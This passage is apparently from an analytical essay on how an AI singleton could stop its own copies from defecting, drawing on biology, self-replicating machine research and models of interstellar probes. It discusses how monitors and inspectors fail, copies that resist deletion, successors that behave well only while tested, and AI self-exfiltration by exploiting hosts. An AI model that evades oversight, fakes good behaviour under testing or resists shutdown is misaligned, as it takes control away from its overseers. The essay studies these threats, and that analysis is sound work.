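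On networks where AI agents post directly to one another, such as Moltbook, a text could spread without a person pasting it. A message that persuaded agents to repost it would be a simple replicator, and agents that paraphrased it would introduce variation. To show natural selection, researchers would need to trace the versions and find that some produced more reposts because of their content. A message's popularity alone would not show this, since thousands of agents may be copying one original post.

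*Persona Parasitology* points out that if AIs pass a pattern on without human help, nothing selects against patterns that harm people. For a singleton, the corresponding danger is a text that spreads through its copies' notes whether or not the copies do useful work. Nothing would stop such a text from spreading if copies with poor results could still pass on their notes.

### Tests of self-copying

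Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy the model itself. Müller and colleagues cite successful attempts, some of which relied on weaknesses in the host computers. These attempts show that copying is possible, and an exact copy inherits everything in the original's weight file, but they do not show heritable variation or differences in fitness.

Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because the viruses multiply at different rates but usually have no source of new variation. AI copies could acquire variation more easily, by keeping notes or by training further after they had spread. It is an assumption, though, that they could then stay ahead of the people trying to delete them.

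The tests are relevant to one safeguard a singleton might use, a central scheduler that decides which copies multiply. An AI that can break into a computer and install itself there could bypass the scheduler, and a singleton's copies would presumably be much better at this than today's models. The singleton could use the same skill to secure its computers, but its defences would have to stop copies that knew everything it knew when it made them.

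## Whether an AI could use the safeguards bodies and colonies use

An AI could build its own version of each main safeguard that bodies and insect colonies have against cheats, and have them working before the first defector appeared.

| In animals | Counterpart in an AI |
|---|---|
| A separate cell lineage produces the eggs and sperm | A master copy that working copies cannot change |
| A body grows from one cell | Every working copy starts from the master copy |
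| Damaged cells destroy themselves | The AI deletes or resets a copy after its task |
| Most cells can divide only so many times | A lineage can make only so many copies |
| Immune cells and worker insects remove cheats | Copies inspect one another |

Engineers have proposed some of these safeguards for self-copying machines, and biologists have built versions of them into bacteria. Shulman's paper on brain emulations describes a population of copied minds that uses several of them together.

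### A master copy that working copies cannot change

If working copies can use the master copy but not alter it, nothing they learn can reach later copies. A defector could still do harm while it ran, but it would leave no descendants unless it found another way to copy itself.

Williams and Murray (2022), in *Integrase-mediated differentiation circuits improve evolutionary stability of burdensome and toxic functions*, built a similar division into bacteria. Bacteria engineered to produce a useful protein grow more slowly, so mutants that stop producing it outgrow the rest. In Williams and Murray's design, cells that carry the production gene but do not use it do most of the reproducing. Some of these cells become workers by rearranging their DNA, which turns on production and removes a gene they need to stay resistant to an antibiotic. When the antibiotic is present, workers can divide only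 a few more times, so a worker that mutates and stops producing leaves few descendants. In their computer model, the population no longer lost its function sooner when production slowed the workers' growth more.

This arrangement is vulnerable to mutant cells that cannot become workers. Selection favours them because becoming a worker effectively ends a reproducing cell's lineage. A master copy stored as a file avoids this problem because a file does not compete or multiply by itself. Storing a file also takes far fewer resources than maintaining reproducing bacteria, which reduce output because they produce nothing.

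Williams and Murray also found that a backup can weaken a safeguard. If they had added a second identical switch, a cell would have stayed resistant to the antibiotic until both switches had worked, so a mutation in either one would have let it keep dividing. They instead put half of the crucial gene in each switch, so that either switch could stop the cell and only a cell with two separate mutations could keep dividing. An AI with two locks on its master copy would likewise have to make sure that each lock was enough by itself.

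A stricter arrangement would keep the master copy out of the working copies' reach. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture", in which self-copying machines carry no instructions for building themselves and a central station sends them each step. The AI could similarly keep its weights in a few guarded data centres and let copies elsewhere send in questions and receive answers. A machine without the weights could not duplicate the AI, even if it tried. Freitas and Merkle note that local control is more robust and adaptable. They think central control is probably safer, but it would also give a defector at the centre power over the whole system.

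Someone could still steal the master copy. Robin Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that most emulations would fear the theft of their minds, partly because a thief could enslave the copies. A defector that stole the master copy would get copies with the original goal, not the defector's. To use them, it would have to retrain them or deceive them about whom they were working for. Deception might be easy, since a newly started copy knows only what is in its instructions.

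### Starting every copy from one file

Making every working copy directly from the master copy avoids long chains of descent, but then all copies start out the same, even though they have different jobs.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson objects that copies working on different tasks adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. The mind that is best at the average task may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He therefore expects a population of short-lived copies of a single mind to innovate much less.

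The AI could instead keep a separate master copy for each kind of work. Suppose it had 1,000 of them, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance a year of acquiring a harmful change. The chance that at least one did so in a given year would be nearly 10%, compared with 0.01% for a single master copy. But each failure would affect only a thousandth of the AI's copies, so the expected share of affected copies would be the same. Specialisation would replace a rare failure of every copy with more frequent failures of small groups, which is an improvement as long as no small group can take over the rest.

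Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from its other parts. If they can't, master copies that specialised in different work might gradually acquire different goals, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of work.

### Deleting copies after a task

In Shulman's proposal, an emulation's owner saves its state when it is rested and at its most productive. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that state and deletes the copy when the task is done. If a task requires preparation, one copy learns what is necessary, and the owner saves that copy's new state and makes further copies from it. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, so for short tasks the safeguard might increase productivity overall. An AI does not get tired, so it would gain less.

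Deletion also leaves little time for a copy's values to change. If an AI had a million copies, and each had a one-in-a-million chance a day of acquiring a harmful goal, about one defector would appear each day. After a year without resets there would be about 365, even if none had copied itself. If every copy were reset each night, no defector would last longer than a day.

Resets make testing more useful too. Shulman suggests examining a saved state with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Because every new copy starts in that state, one thorough examination covers them all, at least until they diverge. A body can't test its cells this way because they already differ by the time it could test them.

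The safeguard is weakest for long jobs. If a copy studies the climate for a year and the AI saves its state every night, the copy at the end of the year is 365 saves away from the master copy. *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of experienced time. Frequent archives would help an AI work out when a copy changed and restore an earlier version, but only after the AI had noticed the change.

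Shulman's emulations accept deletion because they care about the group or do not regard deletion as death. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teleporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A copy that only wants malaria cured has even less reason to object, if its replacement will work just as hard. But a copy that has acquired a different goal may be the only one pursuing it, so defectors would have the most reason to resist deletion, and the AI couldn't rely on its copies' consent.

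Experiments with bacteria show how hard it is to build a reliable self-destruct mechanism into something that reproduces. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues, 2022) describes gut bacteria engineered to cut up their own DNA when exposed to a certain chemical. With the best early versions, between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 survived, mostly because mutations had stopped the cell from making the cutting enzyme. Giving the cells four copies of the enzyme's gene reduced survival only about tenfold, because the mechanism then failed mainly through the molecules that guide the enzyme. Adding a second guide worked much better but also killed many cells that had not been exposed to the chemical. After the researchers corrected this, fewer than one cell in 400 million survived exposure. A later version still worked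 after 224 generations.

Even that rate could leave up to 2,500 survivors among a trillion copies. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, a 2025 commentary, reports that combined safeguards can reduce escapes to one in 10 billion, which would still leave 100 survivors among a trillion. It also warns that reaching zero may be impossible. According to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, a switch that depends on a single gene will almost certainly fail somewhere in a population large enough to treat a field.

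These figures do not carry over directly to AI. A kill switch in a bacterium is part of the cell it has to kill, so a mutation can break the switch, but an AI can shut down a copy from outside by cutting the power to the copy's chips. An AI could also make shutdown the default, so that copies stop unless they are told to continue. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second if the remote control stops transmitting. An AI's copies might need fresh permission every hour to continue. A defector would then have to obtain or forge permission, which is harder than hiding. However, a failure in the system that issued permissions could stop every copy at once, including those that run hospitals.

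### Limiting the number of copies

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), the engineer Alex Ellery adapts the cell's limit on divisions for self-copying machines on the Moon. Each machine carries a strip of blank memory cells and physically removes one before it copies itself. Its offspring receive the shortened strip, and the lineage stops growing when no memory cells remain. If every machine makes two others in each generation and keeps working, the population triples each time and reaches about 1.6 million after 13 generations.

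A lineage cannot evade this limit by copying itself faster, as it could with periodic inspection. If it copies itself twice as fast, it uses up its strip in half the time and makes no more copies in total. It can still gain by making more offspring per generation. With three instead of two, 13 generations would produce 67 million machines. Ellery's design therefore needs another counter for the number of offspring, and Ellery warns that if the offspring counter fails, the machines could multiply without control, as cancer cells do. As a last resort, a machine that starts a third offspring would activate a stored virus that disables its own neural networks.

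The strip applies equally to loyal machines and defectors, and a defector with 1.6 million descendants could do a lot of damage. An AI could set a far lower limit, because it can start a new lineage from the master copy whenever it needs one. It might let a working copy start helpers but not let those helpers start their own. The main drawback would be delay when a job needed more helpers than expected. The AI could also keep the count in a central register, which would be harder for a copy to alter than a counter it carried itself.

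A shortage of parts can limit copying too. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, propose that lunar machines should depend on salt from Earth and on metals from a single site on the Moon, so that people could withhold either one to stop the machines from multiplying. AI copies depend on chips in a similar way. If the AI controlled every chip factory, defectors could multiply only by taking chips from other copies.

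Ellery and Eiben also consider building all the machines in one central factory, but reject this as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication, which is exponential growth. A singleton that already ran the world would have less need to grow quickly, so it could accept restrictions that would cripple a new colony on the Moon.

### Copies that inspect one another

Copies made from Shulman's saved states could form a police force in which every officer started with the same tested loyalties. There might be one officer for every other resident. An AI could also run many inspectors. With one for every ten working copies, inspectors would make up about 9% of the population.

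Identical inspectors make the same mistakes. Suppose each inspector misses one defector in ten. If the mistakes are independent, three inspectors together will miss only one in 1,000. But if half of the defectors each inspector misses are of a kind none can recognise, three inspectors together will miss about one in 20, and so will 1,000 inspectors.

Shulman proposes a partial solution for a world with several powers. Two nations that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams, each containing AI copies from both sides. Every member would have its own way to raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public so nobody could hide a code in them, and the teams would regularly return to their saved states. This works because the members have different origins and loyalties. If a singleton grew from one AI, all its inspectors would come from the same lineage.

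A singleton could create some of that variety by training inspectors on different data, giving them different information about the copies they inspect, or keeping older versions of itself to inspect newer ones. It could also use simple programs that only count copies or measure how much hardware each one uses. A defector could not persuade such a program, although it might learn to stay below the limits. But inspectors that differ enough to have different blind spots might also have different goals, so the singleton would need to inspect them too.

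Inspectors can become defectors themselves, much as worker bees that destroy others' eggs sometimes lay their own. An inspector is especially well placed to defect because it has information about what the others check for and can approve copies that share its goal. The AI could reduce this danger by resetting inspectors often, assigning them at random and barring them from starting copies. Resetting an inspector also erases what it learned about the latest tricks. The AI could give every new inspector a list of known tricks, but an earlier inspector could tamper with the list.

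Cutting off communication would make it harder for copies to conspire. Ellery and Eiben would let their machines receive messages but not send any to one another, and would fix the weights of the machines' neural networks so that they could not learn. They acknowledge that this is a problem even for simple machines, because each needs some adjustment for small differences in how it was made. An AI's copies would lose far more, because they could no longer share discoveries or correct one another.

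### Foresight and redesign

Evolution strengthens a body's safeguards only after cheating cells have left some bodies with fewer descendants. An AI could test its safeguards in advance by planting harmless imitation defectors among its copies and measuring how many the inspectors caught and how long that took. It could then postpone growth until the results were good enough. The test would cover only the kinds of defectors that the AI had thought of.

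An AI can also find a weak point and remove it. In *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010) studied a genetic circuit, an engineered set of genes, that bacteria lost in fewer than 20 generations. The same mutation repeatedly caused the loss by deleting the DNA between two stretches with similar sequences. When the researchers replaced one stretch with an unrelated one that did the same job, the circuit lasted more than twice as long. They found this solution by examining the mutation, whereas natural selection could take many generations to find it.

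Freitas and Merkle quote a more optimistic claim by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. He says that building a self-copying molecular machine does not mean building one that can evolve, which would be "a distinct and challenging goal". This is probably right about machines whose parts stop working after almost any change. It is less reassuring about AI copies that learn, because learning is meant to produce changes that work. Freitas and Merkle also warn that self-copying machines become less safe as they gather more information from their surroundings and pass more versatile memories to their offspring.

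In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could use error correction to preserve a detailed specification of almost any goal without loss, and that institutions run by such AI could pursue that goal for millions or even trillions of years. If a later AI was unsure what the goal required in a new situation, it could restart a stored mind in its original state and ask it.

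The original mind could judge whether its successors still interpreted the goal correctly, which error-correcting codes cannot do. But it would learn about the new situation from its successors, and a successor whose goal had changed could describe it misleadingly.

### Replacing the master copy with a better one

A singleton might want a better master copy because the current one cannot solve some problem, such as a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of defector. Its safeguards would be most at risk when it replaced the master copy. A harmful change in a working copy has to escape inspection, deletion and limits on copying before it can spread, but once the AI approves a harmful change to the master copy, the same safeguards distribute and protect that change.

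To breed a better version of an AI, Shulman suggests giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, testing the results and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. He expects this to improve productivity enormously. But it would favour copies that were good at passing the tests, and a flaw in the template would spread to every copy made from it.

The AI would also have to decide what to compare a candidate with. Freitas and Merkle report that a researcher named Luksha distinguished machines that stay close to their parent from machines that stay close to an original ancestor. Suppose the AI accepts any successor that disagrees with the current version on no more than 1% of test decisions. After 50 replacements, the latest version could disagree with the original on half of them. If the AI instead compares each candidate with the original, their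 disagreement can never exceed 1%. But the original may be unable to judge decisions about things that did not exist in its time, and some disagreements will correct its mistakes.

Another disadvantage of small steps is that they require more replacements, each of which could corrupt the goal. If each replacement has a 0.1% chance of corrupting it without anyone noticing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 replacements will. Ten larger replacements would be safer overall unless each had nearly a 10% chance of corrupting the goal. Larger replacements could be that risky, because the more capable a candidate is than its judges, the more easily it can mislead them.

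A cautious AI could run the new version in a few copies first and expand its use gradually. This would catch faults that show up in ordinary work, but it might miss a new version that had a different goal and knew it was being tested, since that version would have good reason to behave well until the old one was gone. The AI could therefore keep the old version running and let only that version issue permissions and change the master copy. The new version would do the difficult work without controlling which copies existed. Copies of the old version could also inspect the new ones, and would have different blind spots from them. This arrangement would protect the original goal for as long as the old version understood the new one's work well enough to refuse it.

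An AI can contain defectors among its working copies indefinitely if it removes them faster than they multiply. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control machines that learn and evolve, and they conclude that "partial control is no control". That conclusion is too strong for working copies but closer to the truth for the master copy, where a single mistake can be enough to lose control.

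Shulman warns that emulations in fierce competition might have to adopt changes that made them more productive, even if the changes could drive them insane or alter their values. A singleton has no competitors, so it could spend a century testing a successor or never replace its master copy. Keeping the same master copy would avoid the risk of a bad replacement, but the AI would then have to deal with every later problem using the abilities it already had.

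## Copies spread across space and long times

An AI whose copies were all on Earth could question any of them and get an answer within a second. If it sent copies to other stars, each exchange would take years, so safeguards that depend on quick inspection would stop working. Most research on self-copying spacecraft comes from the debate over the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no sign of other civilisations when their probes have had ample time to cross the Galaxy. The models are speculative, but they depend on the error rate, the number of generations and how fast each kind of probe spreads, and the same quantities matter for an AI's copies.

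### The delay between a defection and a response

Suppose a defector takes over the AI's colony at a star 10 light-years away. The news takes 10 years to reach home, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 20 years to arrive. A defector that doubled its hardware every year would have a billion times as much when the fleet arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that robots starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could take Mercury apart and surround the Sun with solar collectors in about 31 years. The defector might therefore already control much of its star's energy before the fleet reached it.

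The defector could also leave. If it fled directly away from home at half the speed of light, and pursuers left home at 80% of the speed of light when the news arrived there, they would catch it 60 years after the defection, 40 light-years from home. If it fled as fast as they did, they could not catch it until it stopped. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the expansion of the universe would put some fugitives permanently out of reach.

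Hourly permission to keep running would not help much either. A permission that reached the colony today would have left home 10 years ago, and the AI would have based it on reports the colony sent 10 years before that. So each colony would need its own master copy, inspectors and system for issuing permissions. These could stop an ordinary defector as quickly as on Earth, but if they failed, help would take decades to arrive.

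### Selection at the frontier

A colony that spends time on the original goal may lose new territory to one that only expands. Suppose stars are 5 light-years apart and probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 50 years. Defectors spend 50 years at each star building new probes, and loyal copies spend another 50 years on the original goal before they launch theirs. Defectors advance one star every 100 years and loyal copies one every 150, so defectors spread 1.5 times as fast.

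If a defector arises at the edge of a flat, disc-shaped territory, and neither side can take stars that the other holds, the defectors' share of the frontier grows as:

share = √(s² − 1) × ln(r/r₀) / π

Here s is the defectors' speed divided by the loyal copies' speed, r₀ is the radius of the territory when the defector arises, and r is its radius later. Once the radius has grown tenfold, defectors that are 1.5 times as fast hold 82% of the frontier, and defectors that are only 1% faster hold 10%. The AI could therefore limit its losses by launching new probes first and serving the goal afterwards.

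Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out which behaviour such selection would eventually favour. If a colony could launch 1,000 probes and one in ten survived to found a new colony, it would have 100 successors. But it could leave much earlier with only ten probes and still expect one successor, and a lineage that did this would pull ahead of the rest. Hanson concludes that colonies at the very edge launch so early that on average only one of each colony's probes succeeds. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

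Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that support only slow growth remain unused, so a slower wave of loyal copies might still have plenty to use. Hanson mentions slower waves but does not analyse them in detail.

The conclusion follows only if colonists' values differ or can change, colonies make their own decisions, and whoever reaches a star first can keep it. The process must also have run long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier. Hanson does not calculate how long that would take.

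Values could differ because several groups with different aims set out together. Selection would then begin at once. Error correction would not prevent it, because each group would copy its own values accurately. A singleton's probes would all descend from one original, so its defectors would have to arise later, through copying errors, learning or redesign.

In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton would be as coordinated as possible when it launched its probes, but it might not stay that way. Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so people might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all of them. An AI would have the same reason to set its copies' rules before they left.

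### Reaching every star in two or three generations

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could launch probes directly at every galaxy it can reach, instead of spreading in short hops. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and larger equipment from an asteroid. The replicators that arrive would build launchers and send probes to nearly every star in their galaxy, so colonisation would take only two or three generations of replicators.

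In the fastest version, probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and can reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. The plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy to allow for collisions with dust, or 165 billion in all. The launch needs at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output in any of the versions. With a 500-tonne replicator, which assumes much more conservative engineering, it could need up to 11,400 years of that output.

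Armstrong and Sandberg present this as a reply to Hanson, because colonists' values have little opportunity to evolve over so few generations. If one in a billion of the 165 billion probes were a defector, there would be about 165 defectors. A few might each take over a galaxy, but by the time they had built launchers, loyal probes would have reached or be approaching almost every other galaxy. The defectors would have almost nowhere left to expand, and the AI would lose only a tiny part of its territory.

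Hanson's colonists can also choose how far to fly, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous long flights are. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their estimate of dust between galaxies is one of the weakest parts of the plan. If large dust particles were ten times as common, travelling beyond the nearest galaxies would be difficult.

*Space races*, a follow-up to their paper, notes that competition among the colonists might lead to different strategies, because the plan uses limited resources and does not aim for the greatest possible speed. A singleton would face this competition only if some of its probes had already defected.

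### Machines that build worse machines

Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that hardware errors, not software errors, would stop self-copying probes before they had spread far. Each machine is slightly inaccurate, so it builds a slightly less accurate copy.

In Kowald's model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S = qⁿ of its original quality, and the time it needs to build a copy is:

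T = k/(S − S_d)

S_d is the quality at which copying fails, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality, so q is 0.95, and that copying fails when quality falls to 10%. It takes 500 years to build the first copy and another 500 to travel to the next star, 5 light-years away. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000 years. They fail after 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light-years.

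In the model, every generation is worse than the last, but Kowald accepts that this is avoidable. Cells face the same problem because ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. The loss of quality in probes could also level off. For example, if each new probe inherited half of its parent's loss and added a new loss of 5%, the total would settle at 10%.

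Kowald therefore argues mainly from the builders' motives. More accurate copying is slower, and builders who live for at most a few thousand years would not care whether their probes still worked in a million years. This reasoning does not apply to an AI that does not age and plans for the distant future. The model also gives all probes of the same generation the same quality. If quality varied, better-made probes would leave more descendants, and selection would counteract the decline.

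Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions, and precise measurement and calibration can protect the hardware. This is a good answer in principle, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects the real limits are the difficulty of making every part from local materials and the ageing of those parts. Another question raised in the article is whether any material could survive a journey of more than 10,000 years.

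Either problem might stop an AI from spreading, but neither would favour defectors. A worn-out probe leaves fewer descendants, whatever its goal.

### Probes that prey on other probes

A defector might find it easier to take apart another probe than to mine an asteroid. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, models what would happen if some probes did this. The populations at each star follow equations that biologists use for predators and prey:

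dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP

R is the number of ordinary probes and P is the number of predators, both in thousands. K is the number of ordinary probes the star can support, b is their growth rate, and d is the rate at which predators destroy them. The predators' growth depends on g, and their death rate is m. Probes also travel between the 500 stars in the simulation.

Forgan finds that ordinary probes survive in large numbers, either in a steady state or in cycles that last millions of years, so predators do not explain why people have seen no probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, criticise some of Forgan's assumptions but reach the same conclusion.

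The result is less reassuring for a singleton. In one of Forgan's examples, a star can support 20,000 ordinary probes. Without travel between stars, the equations settle at 1,000 ordinary probes and about 430 predators. The AI would survive, but with only 5% of the ordinary probes the star can support. A star that could support more probes would not help, because the predators keep multiplying until R falls to m/g, which does not depend on K.

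The simulation starts with predators already present, so it cannot show how often they would arise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large enough copying error could stop a probe from recognising its relatives, and it would then treat them as raw material. Accurate copying would make such errors very rare, but a colony that redesigned its probes might introduce the same fault.

Predators that arose late would also have trouble catching up. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the original probes spread in every direction at the highest possible speed. A mutant starts later and, like the originals, has to stop to copy itself, so the area it has reached is always smaller. For the same reason, loyal copies have trouble catching a defector already ahead of them.

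### Safeguards that travel with the probes

People could stop machines on the Moon from multiplying by withholding a material they need, but a probe at another star gets its materials locally. Ellery therefore considers error correction more suitable for interstellar probes than this kind of kill switch. The counter that limits how many generations a lineage can produce would also work without contact with home. If every machine made two others in each generation, 24 generations would give about 282 billion machines by Ellery's formula (the paper says 424 billion). That is slightly more than the number of stars in the Milky Way.

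Even the last of those machines would be only 24 generations of copying from the original, which leaves little time for cumulative selection. But if one probe lost its counter, it could keep expanding after the others had stopped. A single failure near the frontier might be enough for this one-step selection if unclaimed territory remained.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest filling that territory first. A civilisation could send "police probes" to most of the universe before anyone escaped, and the probes could stay there indefinitely to prevent unauthorised changes. Probes already in place would not have to wait for news from home. But the AI could not quickly replace any that failed, so it would have to rely on their design for a very long time.

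### Error rate, generations and redesign

Whether harmful changes accumulate depends on how often they occur and how many generations separate a copy from the original. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, so copies that travel 5 light-years per generation would take 20,000 generations to cross it. The table shows the chance that a line of descent has acquired at least one harmful change, assuming no selection.

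| Chance of a harmful change per generation | After 3 generations | After 20,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 3 in a billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 27% | Almost 100% |

With accurate copying, drift is negligible even over 20,000 generations. Selection could still matter, because a defector that arose early in a series of short hops would have thousands of generations to spread, compared with hardly any if there were only three. If each generation redesigned the next, however, even three might be too many.

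Armstrong and Sandberg count generations of probes, but a colony would also change after its probe landed. A colony that replaced its copies every day for a million years would go through 365 million generations. Making each copy from a local master would prevent such long chains of descent, so the main danger would again be errors in replacing the master. At the 0.1% risk per replacement assumed earlier, most colonies would have a corrupted goal after 1,000 replacements, and those goals would probably not all be the same.

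The AI could forbid its colonies from replacing their master copies, or let them install only versions it had tested at home. A colony 1,000 light-years away would then wait at least 2,000 years for a solution to a new problem. Defectors that redesigned themselves freely in the meantime might become faster or better at fighting.

Selection for fast expansion would end once no unclaimed territory was left. After that, a corrupted colony could grow only by conquering its neighbours, which would be difficult if defenders had a strong advantage.
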